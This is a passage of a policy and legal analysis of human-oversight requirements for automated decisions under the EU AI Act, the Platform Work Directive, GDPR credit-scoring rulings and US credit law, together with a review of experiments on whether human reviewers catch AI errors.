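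The duty would also be hard to enforce. A court usually cannot tell from one mistaken decision whether the reviewer relied too much on the software, and people may disagree about whether the decision was mistaken. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system that invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, below the provider's fairness threshold of 80 per cent, but an overseer might still judge the selection fair. They think experts could find better evidence in records of how long reviewers spent on each case. Such records exposed the 1.2-second reviews at Cigna.

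Flexible wording is defensible because the Act applies to exam grading, medical devices and border checks, and a measure that helps in one setting may be useless in another. Research on how to reduce automation bias is also unsettled, and Laux and Ruschemeier warn that overcorrection could lead people to reject good advice. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a critical essay on Article 14, accepts that a law covering so many fields has to be open to interpretation. It objects, however, that the Act ignores evidence about the limits of supervision, including evidence that people are less likely to notice failures in a system they trust.

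This defence justifies leaving specific techniques out of the Act, but not a required result. The Act could have required providers and deployers to test whether their reviewers catch errors, and let them choose how to improve. Laux and Ruschemeier believe courts can already reach a similar outcome, because Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system, and a warning that changes nobody's behaviour is not effective. They want the standards to refer to the latest research, so that the duty becomes more demanding as knowledge improves.

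### The 2026 postponement

The Digital Omnibus on AI changed when these duties begin, but not the wording of Article 14. The Parliament confirmed its position on 25 March 2026, and the first political trilogue took place the next day, according to the Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations* (2026). By 17 April the two sides agreed on most of the text. The Parliament adopted the Omnibus in June and the Council did so on 29 June, according to European Outdoor Group's *Council final green light on AI Omnibus* (2026).

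The high-risk rules now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to systems inside regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The Commission originally proposed linking the start to when standards became available, with these dates as the deadline. The final law fixes the dates, so companies can plan with more certainty, but the duties will not begin sooner even if the standards are ready early.

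Missing standards are a good reason to delay Article 14, since a provider that guesses wrong may have to redesign its product. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include the deployer's duty in Article 26. Missing standards are a weaker reason to delay that duty, because an employer can choose a trained person and give her authority to overrule the software without a technical standard. She would have less to work with until the provider had to supply proper instructions, but she could still start. A delay limited to providers would have addressed most of the complaint about standards.

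### The directive: a human must take the decision

In *A Right of Social Dialogue on Automated Decision-Making*, Clifford, Goldenfein and colleagues explain that the Platform Work Directive grew partly out of Article 22 of the GDPR. Drivers had already used Article 22 to challenge automated penalties.

The Commission's proposal of December 2021 gave platform workers an explanation of important decisions that software took or supported, a human contact to discuss them with, and a right to have the platform review them. It also required platforms to employ enough people with the competence, training and authority to monitor the effects of their systems, and barred platforms from punishing those people for overriding the software. But the proposal did not stop software from suspending workers, so a human might have looked at a driver's case only after she had lost access to the app and complained.

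The 2024 directive kept these rights and added that a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that does equal harm, so a human now decides the case rather than only hearing appeals. The rule has no exception for contracts or consent, and no feasibility clause. A smaller change weakened the proposal by giving all platforms two weeks to answer a request for review, up from one week for most of them.

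If the invented employer were a platform, the new rule would forbid the 50 dismissals that software decided alone. It would do less about the 400 in which a manager acted mainly on a score, because the platform could say that the manager made the decision. The directive does not define how carefully she must consider the decision. But the rights to an explanation and a review would cover all 750 dismissals in which software took part. A manager who might have to justify the result in writing could not safely ignore the file.

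The mandate also protects self-employed workers, whom California's legislators removed from SB 947. It protects overseers who overrule the software, much as the vetoed AB 2575 would have protected California's nurses and doctors.

### The presumption of employment

The directive's most disputed rule concerned employment status. The Commission proposed that the law presume a worker to be an employee if the platform met two of five indicators of control, such as setting pay or supervising work electronically. The platform could then try to prove otherwise.

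The final presumption still puts the burden of proof on the platform, as Fisher Phillips' *New EU Platform Work Directive Impacts Freelancers and Gig Economy* notes. But it no longer uses a list of indicators and instead depends on facts that show direction and control under national law. Internet Policy Review's *A window of opportunity at risk* notes that this leaves key choices to the member states. A government could define control more broadly than the Commission did, or so narrowly that few workers benefit. On the scorecard, this would count as "left vague" if it were part of the human oversight mandate.

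### National laws arrive slowly

The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly. The Platform Work Directive requires governments to pass their own laws, with a deadline of 2 December 2026. Until they do, a worker generally can't enforce the directive against a private company.

Many governments were behind schedule as the deadline for transposing the Platform Work Directive approached. Germany was still drafting its law in May, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026). In *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, Szabová (2026) described progress across the EU in August as slow. The Czech Republic had published a draft by then, but expected its main provisions to start on 1 January 2027, a month after the deadline. In countries without a national law, platform workers still have to rely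 mainly on the GDPR if software suspends them.

### Why the outcomes differ

Part of the difference comes from what each law regulates. The AI Act covers products, so its drafters needed wording that would suit both medical scanners and exam-marking systems. The directive covers one kind of business, so its drafters could more easily write precise clauses about the decisions that hurt workers most, such as account suspensions. This is consistent with the explanation that "properly" and "commensurate" were corrections, but it does not support that explanation for the police exception, which is as specific as anything in the directive.

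Bargaining between governments probably mattered more than bargaining within the European Parliament. Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act in 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Act*. It approved the final text by 523 to 46, with 49 abstentions. With majorities that large, its negotiators did not need vague wording to win votes in Parliament. The Council of the EU, by contrast, described its position as a "delicate balance" in its *General Approach on AI Act* (2022). The exception for police and border authorities also served governments' own interests as users of the technology.

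Governments also caused the main weakening of the directive. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 that kept a list of indicators, but too few governments supported it. A new deal in February 2024 dropped the list, and enough governments accepted it in March. The December deal had already guaranteed human oversight of decisions such as suspending accounts, and the February deal kept that guarantee.

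Cost is a plausible reason. A platform whose drivers become employees may owe them minimum wages, holiday pay and social contributions. Having a person decide each suspension costs far less, so companies and governments that opposed the directive had more reason to fight the presumption than the oversight rules. Unions, which supported the directive, may also have valued the oversight rules more once the presumption became uncertain. The drafts cannot show whether anyone traded one for the other.

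### The scorecard

The marks in the table compare the Commission's 2021 proposals with the laws adopted in 2024, except that the AI Act's start date reflects the 2026 postponement. The table leaves out the presumption of employment because that is not a duty of human oversight.

| Part of the mandate | AI Act | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Narrowed: the filter exempts systems that do not materially influence decisions | Kept: explanation and review cover decisions that software takes or supports |
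| Who reviews | Strengthened: deployers must assign competent people with authority and support | Kept: trained staff with authority and protection from punishment |
| What the human does | Narrowed: "fully" to "properly" understand. Strengthened: separate checks of biometric matches | Strengthened: must decide suspensions and terminations |
| Timing | Kept: while the system is in use | Strengthened: a human decides before a suspension. Narrowed: up to two weeks to answer a request for review |
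| Exceptions | Narrowed: police, migration and border uses may escape the two-person check. Left vague: "proportionate" | Kept: no feasibility clause |
| Start date | Narrowed: sixteen months later for stand-alone systems, twelve for systems inside regulated products | Kept: two years for national laws, though some are late |

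## Credit: how courts and sector laws widened a narrow text

The scope of a human oversight requirement can widen after enactment without an amendment. Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing", but in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) applied it to credit scores that banks use when making their own lending decisions. Seven weeks earlier, the EU had adopted a consumer credit law with a much broader trigger for human oversight. The United States has regulated credit scoring since the 1970s without giving applicants a federal right to a human reviewer.

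### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA, a private German credit bureau, has data on more than 68 million people, according to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. It uses the past behaviour of people with similar characteristics to estimate how likely someone is to repay a loan, and sells the score to banks and other companies.

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions.

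If SCHUFA was right, the score was only preparation for a decision, and Article 22 did not apply to SCHUFA. It also would not have applied to a bank whose employee considered the score before refusing the loan, because a human had taken part. OQ would also have struggled to get an explanation, because SCHUFA would have had no duty to give one and a bank generally doesn't know how the bureau calculated a score.

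In CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the judges closed this gap by treating the score itself as the decision. They checked each of Article 22's three conditions:

- There must be a "decision". The GDPR does not define the word, and the judges read it broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay.
- The decision must be solely automated. Nobody disputed this, because software produced the score.
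- The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

A bureau's score falls under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges warned that a narrower reading would let companies get around the article when three parties are involved.

The ruling moved the question of human involvement from the bank, where an employee may sign the refusal, to the credit bureau, where nobody reviews the score. It did not change the meaning of "solely". What the bank's employee does still affects the outcome, but only as evidence of how heavily the bank relies on the score.

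The same reasoning could apply outside lending. If the invented employer bought its scores from another company, Article 22 might now cover the 400 dismissals in which a manager acted mainly on a score, as well as the 50 that software decided alone. The European Parliament's rejected wording would have covered both groups. But an employer that calculated its own scores could argue that the ruling does not apply, because only two parties are involved and the worker can ask the employer for an explanation.

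The ruling also places the duties on the credit bureau, SCHUFA. Its staff can correct a score, but only the bank can grant the loan.

### A human where the text did not mention one

The CJEU filled another gap in Article 22, which does not explicitly require national laws that authorise solely automated decisions to provide for human intervention. The court held that such laws must include at least the right to obtain human intervention, to give one's point of view and to challenge the decision. It relied on a recital, which is not binding on its own.

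The CJEU used the same recital in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit too weak in an automated assessment. The information the credit bureau later gave her suggested her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the bureau had not explained the assessment properly, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling accepted the bureau's answer, even though the bureau had provided no further information.

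The CJEU held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the software reached its result. A complex formula is not enough, because few people could understand it, but a court could accept a statement of how far changes in the personal data would have altered the result. A member of the House of Lords had sought something similar in his failed amendment to the UK's data bill.

A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the customer may see. The judges also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access if disclosure would compromise a trade secret.

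### Who has to prove that the lender relied on the score?

Courts in Germany and Austria have since disagreed about how much evidence a person needs about a bank's use of their credit score. The bank knows how it used the score, but the person is often suing the credit bureau.

The Bayreuth regional court addressed this problem in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025). If a company pays for a credit bureau's services, the court presumes the score strongly influenced the company's decision unless someone proves otherwise. Another German court required the person being scored to show specifically that a company had based its decision on the score.

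Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), took a narrower view than Bayreuth in June 2026. It held that the right to an explanation depends on an actual decision under Article 22 in which the score played a decisive role. The party challenging the lower court's judgment had argued that the right should not apply merely because the score might "somehow, somewhere, sometime" have contributed to an automated decision.

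Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on 21 October 2026 in four cases against SCHUFA. SCHUFA had already given the claimants tables of their scores, repayment probabilities and the kinds of data used, but they wanted to know more about the scoring method. According to Nicolas's *SCHUFA-Urteil* (2026), they can get more information if a company's contract decision depended decisively on the score. The judges sent all four cases back to Dresden for new hearings (n-tv, *Auskunft über Schufa-Score*, 2026).

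Reporters disagreed about who had won. According to Nicolas's headline, the court had sided with the data collectors. Hesse (2026), in *SCHUFA vor Gericht*, wrote that SCHUFA need not disclose more for now but that the court had strengthened consumers' position on proof. Schebitz (2026), in *SCHUFA-Auskunft*, saw greater clarity but also higher hurdles.

Bayreuth's presumption and the burden of proof in California's SB 947 both require less proof from a person who cannot see how a company used a score. Without such a rule, the gap that the CJEU closed could partly reopen, because a bank could say that its staff weigh every score carefully and an applicant would struggle to disprove it.

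### Germany writes a law for scoring

The CJEU's ruling classed German credit bureaus' scores as prohibited decisions wherever lenders drew strongly on them, unless an exception applied. Germany's scoring law, section 31 of its data protection act, regulated only the use of scores, and the referring court doubted that it was a valid exception. The bureaus therefore had a reason to want a new law, even one that imposed new duties on them.

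The government approved a draft on 7 February 2024, two months after the ruling. The bill that reached the Bundestag would have replaced section 31 with a new section 37a, but it lapsed at the end of the parliamentary term, as Blasek (2025) notes. The governing parties later added a revised section 37a to a bill on consumer credit. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026) contains the version that the legal affairs committee approved on 15 April 2026, which was due to take effect on 20 November.

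The committee's text allows automated scoring on several conditions. Bureaus may not use a person's age, sex, name, address, social media data or bank transactions to calculate a score. On request, they must disclose the data and criteria they used and the weights of the most influential ones. A person may contest a decision based on a score and obtain a decision "by a natural person", which is a clearer requirement than the GDPR's "human intervention".

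The rule on addresses is unusual because its drafters explained what was wrong with a word like "solely". The old law barred scores based "exclusively" on address data, so a bureau could comply by adding one fact of another kind. The committee wrote that "exclusively" had created ways around the ban, and it banned address data from scoring altogether, despite an objection to a total ban in February from the technology association Bitkom (2026).

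The committee's cost estimate suggests that few people would get a human decision. It assumed 8 million enquiries a year, 5 per cent of them with a result that was not positive, and a challenge in 5 per cent of those cases. That would produce 20,000 challenges, which the committee called a very rough estimate, and leave 380,000 results unchallenged. The committee allowed 15 minutes for each challenge, at a total cost of €170,000 a year. Because the 15 minutes included gathering data and writing a reply, they would leave little time to reconsider a complicated case.

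Credit bureaus disagreed about the draft section 37a. SCHUFA described it as a secure legal framework in a parliamentary lobby register entry, *Umsetzung der Transparenzanforderungen gewährleisten, Klarstellung d. Zweckbegrenzung der zur Score-Erstellung genutzten Daten* (2024). CRIF, a rival bureau, complained in *Änderungen des §37a BDSG für mehr Rechtssicherheit* (2024) that parts of the draft violated EU law.

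The opposition party AfD objected that Section 37a leaves the GDPR's consent exception in place, so a bureau might ask applicants to consent to the use of otherwise forbidden data. People who need a loan may feel unable to refuse. The new law would then protect them less than its list of banned data suggests.

SCHUFA introduced a new scoring method in March 2026. Blasek reports that its old scores for six industries used more than 250 criteria, some of them hard to explain. SCHUFA dates its move towards transparency to 2022, before the CJEU's ruling, so the ruling may have sped up the change without causing it. In June, *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the consumer federation vzbv, examined continuing complaints that the new score was hard to understand.

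### A broader trigger for loans

The Consumer Credit Directive has a broad trigger in its own text, so no court had to widen it. The Commission proposed the directive on 30 June 2021, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service, and the EU adopted it in October 2023. Its right to human intervention applies whenever a creditworthiness check "involves" automated processing of personal data. The right therefore applies even when a loan officer treats a score as one input among several and the score does not decide the outcome.

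If the invented employer's 1,000 dismissals were loan refusals, a rule limited to decisions based "solely" on automated processing would cover 50 of them. The SCHUFA ruling would cover up to 450 if an outside bureau supplied the scores, and the directive would cover all 750 that involved software.

The proposal already had this broad trigger, worded as "profiling or other automated processing". Dropping "profiling" from the final text made little difference, since profiling is a form of automated processing. The proposal gave consumers the right to have a person review the decision, to get an explanation, and to state their views and contest the result. The final directive describes human intervention as the right to get an explanation, express a view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. It also requires lenders to tell rejected applicants about their right to a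 human assessment and how to contest the decision.

The directive fills a gap left by the SCHUFA ruling because it places these duties on the lender, which can grant the loan. But it covers only consumer credit, so someone refused an ordinary phone contract, like the customer in Austria, still has to rely on the GDPR.

Guillem Izquierdo, in *Los derechos del consumidor*, warns that these safeguards may do little for consumers. The directive does not require the reviewer to have particular qualifications or to look beyond the original data. Review also happens only on request, and a lender could comply by having an employee confirm that the software applied the lender's criteria correctly.

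The rules have applied since 20 November 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Consumer Credit Directive including data protection measures*. They are too new to show how often lenders change a decision after a review. Governments were supposed to pass their national laws by November 2025, but Germany's parliamentary committee was still amending its bill five months after that deadline.

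The marks below compare Article 22 before and after the two rulings, the directive's proposal with its final text, and Germany's section 31 with the committee's section 37a.

| Part of the mandate | Article 22 | Consumer Credit Directive | German scoring rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Strengthened: includes a bureau's score if the lender draws strongly on it | Kept: any automated processing | Kept: scores used for contracts and credit |
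| Who reviews | Kept: no qualifications | Kept: no qualifications | Kept: no qualifications |
| What the human does | Strengthened: must intervene on request even where a law authorises the decision | Kept: reviews the decision on request | Strengthened: must decide on request |
| Enforcement | Strengthened: a right to an explanation | Strengthened: lenders must tell rejected applicants about the review | Strengthened: bureaus must disclose weights and keep records for a year |

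### How much can courts restore?

The CJEU restored some of what the European Parliament lost in the GDPR negotiations. Its test of whether a lender "draws strongly" on a score covers some of the cases that the Parliament's word "predominantly" would have covered, and people now have a right to the explanation that negotiators had moved into a recital. But the court did not restore the Parliament's requirement that a person assess every such case, so a human still only has to act when somebody asks.

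The judges could interpret the GDPR broadly because it left "decision" undefined and its recital described stronger protections than its articles. They would have less freedom to do so under California's privacy rules, which define what counts as human involvement. Vague drafting helped people here, though it can weaken a mandate when an agency or company fills in the details.

Courts are also slow to restore protection. OQ complained to the regulator in October 2018, and the CJEU did not rule until December 2023. Legislators can then change the result, as Germany's committee did when it wrote a new exception for scoring. The exception had better safeguards, but EU law would have let the committee leave scoring prohibited in many cases.

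### Why American law chose reasons over reviewers

In the 1970s, American legislators worried mainly about human decisions. Some lenders discounted a wife's income because they assumed she would have children and stop working. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to ban discrimination based on sex and marital status, and in 1976 extended it to race, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance, among other grounds.

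The 1976 amendments require lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons or tell them they can request those reasons. The Senate committee responsible argued that lenders who had to explain themselves would be less likely to discriminate, and that applicants could correct mistakes. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender may not just reply that an applicant's score was too low. It must name the main factors, such as length of employment, but need not explain how they counted against her. The kind of explanation the CJEU requires could tell her more.

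Regulation B also sets standards for scoring software. A system qualifies as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" if it is built from data on past applicants, validated with accepted statistical methods and periodically revalidated. The regulation calls every other method, including a loan officer's opinion, a "judgmental system". A qualifying system may use age to predict repayment, as long as age does not count against applicants who are 62 or over. Lenders that use human judgement have less freedom to consider age.

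Later evidence supported the suspicion of human discretion. In 1990, lenders in Boston rejected 28 per cent of Black and Hispanic mortgage applicants and 10 per cent of white ones. *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (1996), by Alicia Munnell and colleagues, found that a gap of about eight percentage points remained after accounting for differences in finances and credit history. Other economists disputed its data and methods. In 2013, the lender Ally agreed to pay $98 million after federal agencies alleged that car dealers' freedom to raise interest rates had made minority borrowers pay more.

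Federal examiners have treated human overrides as a possible source of discrimination. Their 2009 fair lending procedures list a lack of clear guidance on overriding credit scores as a risk factor. A reviewer who can approve a rejected application may do so more often for people who resemble her.

Replacing loan officers with software does not reliably remove racial gaps. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett et al., 2022) found that Black and Latino borrowers paid higher mortgage rates than white borrowers who posed the same risk to the lender. Online lenders had smaller gaps than other lenders on one type of government-backed mortgage and similar gaps on another.

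### Are the substitutes strong enough?

American law uses other safeguards in place of human review, as one would expect if its drafters doubted human judgement. In 1976, though, people made most lending decisions, so Congress was not choosing between a human reviewer and a machine. The history gives good reasons to require explanations and sound statistics, but it does not show that Congress considered and rejected a right to human review.

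The case for leaving review out also depends on how well the substitutes work. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which now writes Regulation B, told lenders that they must give specific reasons even if their algorithms are too complex to explain easily. In 2023, it added that they could not choose a reason from a sample form unless it was the real one. Both made the duty to explain harder to avoid.

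In November 2025, under new leadership, the Bureau proposed ending liability under Regulation B for policies that disproportionately harm a protected group without intent to discriminate. The proposal did not change the duty to give reasons. But unintended harm is the main discrimination risk from a scoring model, so removing that liability would weaken the argument that statistical scoring protects applicants better than a human reviewer does.

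Bank supervisors want banks to have people monitor the model rather than review individual loans. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance calling for "effective challenge", in which knowledgeable people independent of the developers test a model's assumptions and can get it changed. One such reviewer can correct an error that affects thousands of applicants. In October 2025, the Comptroller's office told community banks that it did not require them to validate their models every year. Rejected applicants cannot enforce the 2011 guidance, and it does not bind nonbank lenders.

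Neither an explanation nor a well-tested model helps someone whose data are accurate but misleading. Suppose a woman missed three payments while she was in hospital and has since recovered and returned to work. Credit-reporting law lets her dispute false entries, but her record is accurate. The lender may agree to reconsider, but federal law doesn't require it to. Starting in January, Colorado's 2026 act, which covers lending, will offer some applicants a human review. In the EU, she could already ask the lender to review its decision if it used software in the assessment.

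## Whether human reviewers catch errors: experiments and field studies

Most of the research suggests that human reviewers catch the software's mistakes only under certain conditions. It also shows that these conditions are harder to create than most mandates assume. Cutting them from a draft can therefore do as much damage as cutting the review itself. If reviewers almost never caught mistakes, people would lose little when legislators weakened a mandate.

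### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green concluded from his survey of 41 policies that people mostly can't do the oversight asked of them, and that requiring it makes flawed algorithms look safe. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) cites later research by Sele and Chugunova suggesting that keeping a human in the loop leads people to use AI more but may lower accuracy.

Green also proposes that agencies be required to get democratic approval of their reasons for using an algorithm and of their evidence that the planned oversight works. An agency without such evidence would have to change its plan or do without the tool. His proposal therefore doesn't support legislators who remove human review but keep the software.

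Other critics are less sceptical of review. In a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, Walter (2023) recommends testing human oversight and not relying on it where it fails to prevent harm or makes harm worse. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) accepts that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives, but wants institutions to guard against these problems, for instance by having several people decide together.

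Human review also has purposes other than catching errors. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, links oversight to accountability and empathy as well as to the correction of bias. A dismissed worker may want someone to hear her out and answer for the decision, even if that person rarely changes it. Accuracy experiments don't measure this benefit, and she doesn't get it if the reviewer signs without reading her file.

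### What a reviewer adds on average

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experiments, mostly on older systems that did not generate text. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination did better than either alone when humans were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

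Their update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers generative AI and found much the same. AI agents searched for studies and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average human-AI pair does worse than about 64 per cent of attempts by the better of the two alone.

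The right comparison depends on what would happen without the mandate. If an employer would otherwise let software dismiss people by itself, a reviewer working with the software should be compared with the software alone, and adding the reviewer could lower average accuracy. However, only 171 of the 1,955 results allow a comparison with the better of the human and the software, and the results vary widely between experiments. They also include creative work and measures of speed, which are weak evidence of whether a reviewer would stop a wrongful dismissal.

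In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 exam-style questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer and supporting sources from an AI assistant called CORA and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

The published counts imply that CORA alone would have scored 87.5 per cent. They also show what the physicians did with its mistakes.

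| Physician's final answer | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 577 | 31 |
| Wrong | 67 | 61 |
| **Total** | **644** | **92** |

The physicians ended up with the right answer in a third of the cases that CORA got wrong. But they also gave a wrong answer in 67 cases that CORA got right, so they added more than two errors for each one they avoided.

Whether that makes review a bad idea depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose software recommends 300 dismissals, 15 of them unjustified, and a reviewer performs as the physicians did. She would prevent about 5 of the 15 unjustified dismissals and wrongly reject about 30 of the 285 sound recommendations, so the share of correct decisions would fall from 95 to 87 per cent. A legislature that cares most about wrongful dismissals might accept that, even though the employer would have to keep about 30 people it had grounds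 to dismiss.

The same reasoning supports laws that require human review only for refusals, such as California's SB 1120 on health insurance. A reviewer who sees only refusals can't wrongly deny treatment that the software approved.

### Independent information

The best field evidence in favour of reviewers, now historical, comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, where staff decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a statistical tool that scored each case from 1 to 20. The highest-risk cases were flagged, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop those cases.

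A technical fault then fed wrong data into some of the scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made, using 11,802 cases from before and after the tool was introduced. Staff investigated 66 per cent of all flagged cases, but only 57 per cent of those that the tool had flagged by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the others.

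The recalculated score is also a prediction, so agreeing with it doesn't prove that staff were right. But the visits that followed support their judgement. In the same middle range, the agency offered services in more than half of the investigated cases with scores that were too low, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated cases.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the staff did well partly because they could still hear the caller's account and open the original records. When the tool wrongly counted a family's past contact with the agency as zero, the correct history was on another screen. Staff also had time to look and had learned the job before the tool existed. The researchers couldn't vary these conditions, so they don't know which mattered most.

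In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviewers had no such second source. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each professional made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay. One group of professionals had no software, one had a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and one had a "generic" model that favoured men and Germans. The professionals saw the same six facts about each applicant that the generic model used.

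The reviewers followed the biased model as readily as the fair one. They slightly favoured women when they worked without software, but favoured men when they used the biased model.

The professionals often overrode the models' advice, yet still let the bias through. Even when a model strongly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time, which Gaudeul and colleagues describe as aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. The overrides did not improve the results. The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), shows that bankers with the biased model got back an average of 110 points on a loan of 100, when its advice would have earned them 120. Their own choices were no better than picking at random.

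Sums and small loans are a poor substitute for a real job interview, and the two studies differ in many other ways. But the information available to reviewers is a plausible reason for the different results, because someone who sees only the software's inputs cannot discover that one of them is false. In California, SB 947's change from "independent investigation" to "corroborate" lets employers show their reviewers only those inputs.

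### Seeing the case before the score

Whether reviewers see a suggestion before or after judging a case themselves may also matter. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after researchers told them that a new AI product had suggested a rating for each one. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

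Physicians in the dermatology study, who committed to an answer before seeing the software's, were better at resisting bad advice. They kept their answer in 31 of the 48 cases (65 per cent) where it was right and CORA's was wrong. Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) also gave an initial estimate, of whether a measurement on a tissue sample was above or below 25 per cent. They abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7 per cent. The 560 include assessments where the advice was correct, so this rate isn't comparable with the dermatologists' failure rate of 35 per cent. In another 29 assessments, the software's advice led pathologists to correct a wrong judgement.

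These studies used different tasks, and none directly compared reviewers who saw the AI's opinion before forming their own with reviewers who saw it afterwards. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues made this comparison. Doctors diagnosed better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second, and neither order clearly beat the AI alone. It is therefore sensible for reviewers to form a view first, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for giving them a second source of information.

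Still, a record of a manager's first opinion would help a regulator see whether the manager changed it to match the software's output in every disputed case. None of the mandates compared in earlier sections requires such a record.

### Time per case

A person who signs off 300 decisions in an eight-hour day without a break has 96 seconds for each. That is 80 times as long as Cigna's doctors spent on each refusal with PxDx, but much less than doctors take when they work through a case properly.

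In a 2024 trial, Goh, Gallo and colleagues had 50 physicians diagnose written cases with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians spent an average of 519 seconds on each case with the model and 565 without it. At 519 seconds per case, one reviewer could finish 55 cases in an eight-hour day, so 300 cases a day would require six reviewers. An employer that assigns all 300 to one person is in effect choosing to leave most of the material unread.

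Extra time doesn't guarantee better review. The physicians in that trial scored 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group. In the pathology experiment, the rate of harmful reversals stayed at about 7 per cent under time pressure, but the experts' estimates became less accurate.

None of the experiments in this section tested a 96-second limit. The time a reviewer needs depends on the task, since checking whether two photographs show the same person is faster than reading a medical history. A statute that required records of the time spent on each case would be better than one that set a single minimum for everyone.

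### Authority and the will to use it

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) quotes Sterz and colleagues, who hold that an overseer is effective only with "causal power, epistemic access, self-control, and fitting intentions". The overseer must be able to change the outcome, know enough to see when to change it, stay attentive, and want to do the job well. Legislators can grant the first of these by including the word "authority". This condition needs no experimental support, because a reviewer who can't change decisions can't correct them.

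Reviewers don't need unlimited authority to override automated recommendations. Allegheny's staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop a flagged case, yet they left a third of flagged cases uninvestigated. The requirement may still have discouraged some good overrides.

Reviewers' willingness to disagree is harder to legislate. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the hiring and lending professionals described themselves as representing their employer and showed little willingness to challenge its guidelines. They put the employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software. The EU's Platform Work Directive protects overseers from punishment, which might help people like them, but these studies did not test such protection.

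Freedom to disagree is also not enough to ensure that reviewers catch errors. Every doctor in these experiments was free to reject the software's advice, and many accepted it when it was wrong. California's AB 1979 requires only that a clinician "retains the ability" to exercise independent judgement, which the doctors in these experiments had.

### Training, warnings and explanations

The most direct test of whether training helps reviewers catch errors had discouraging results. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes for six cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted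 errors in three of the six recommendations.

Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent, against 84.9 per cent for the group with clean advice. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. Only half of their cases contained an error, so if scores on the other half were unaffected, the average loss on the cases with errors would be about 28 points. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether training prevented an even larger loss. ChatGPT-4o is now an old model. A newer one may make fewer mistakes, but reviewers would then get less practice at finding them.

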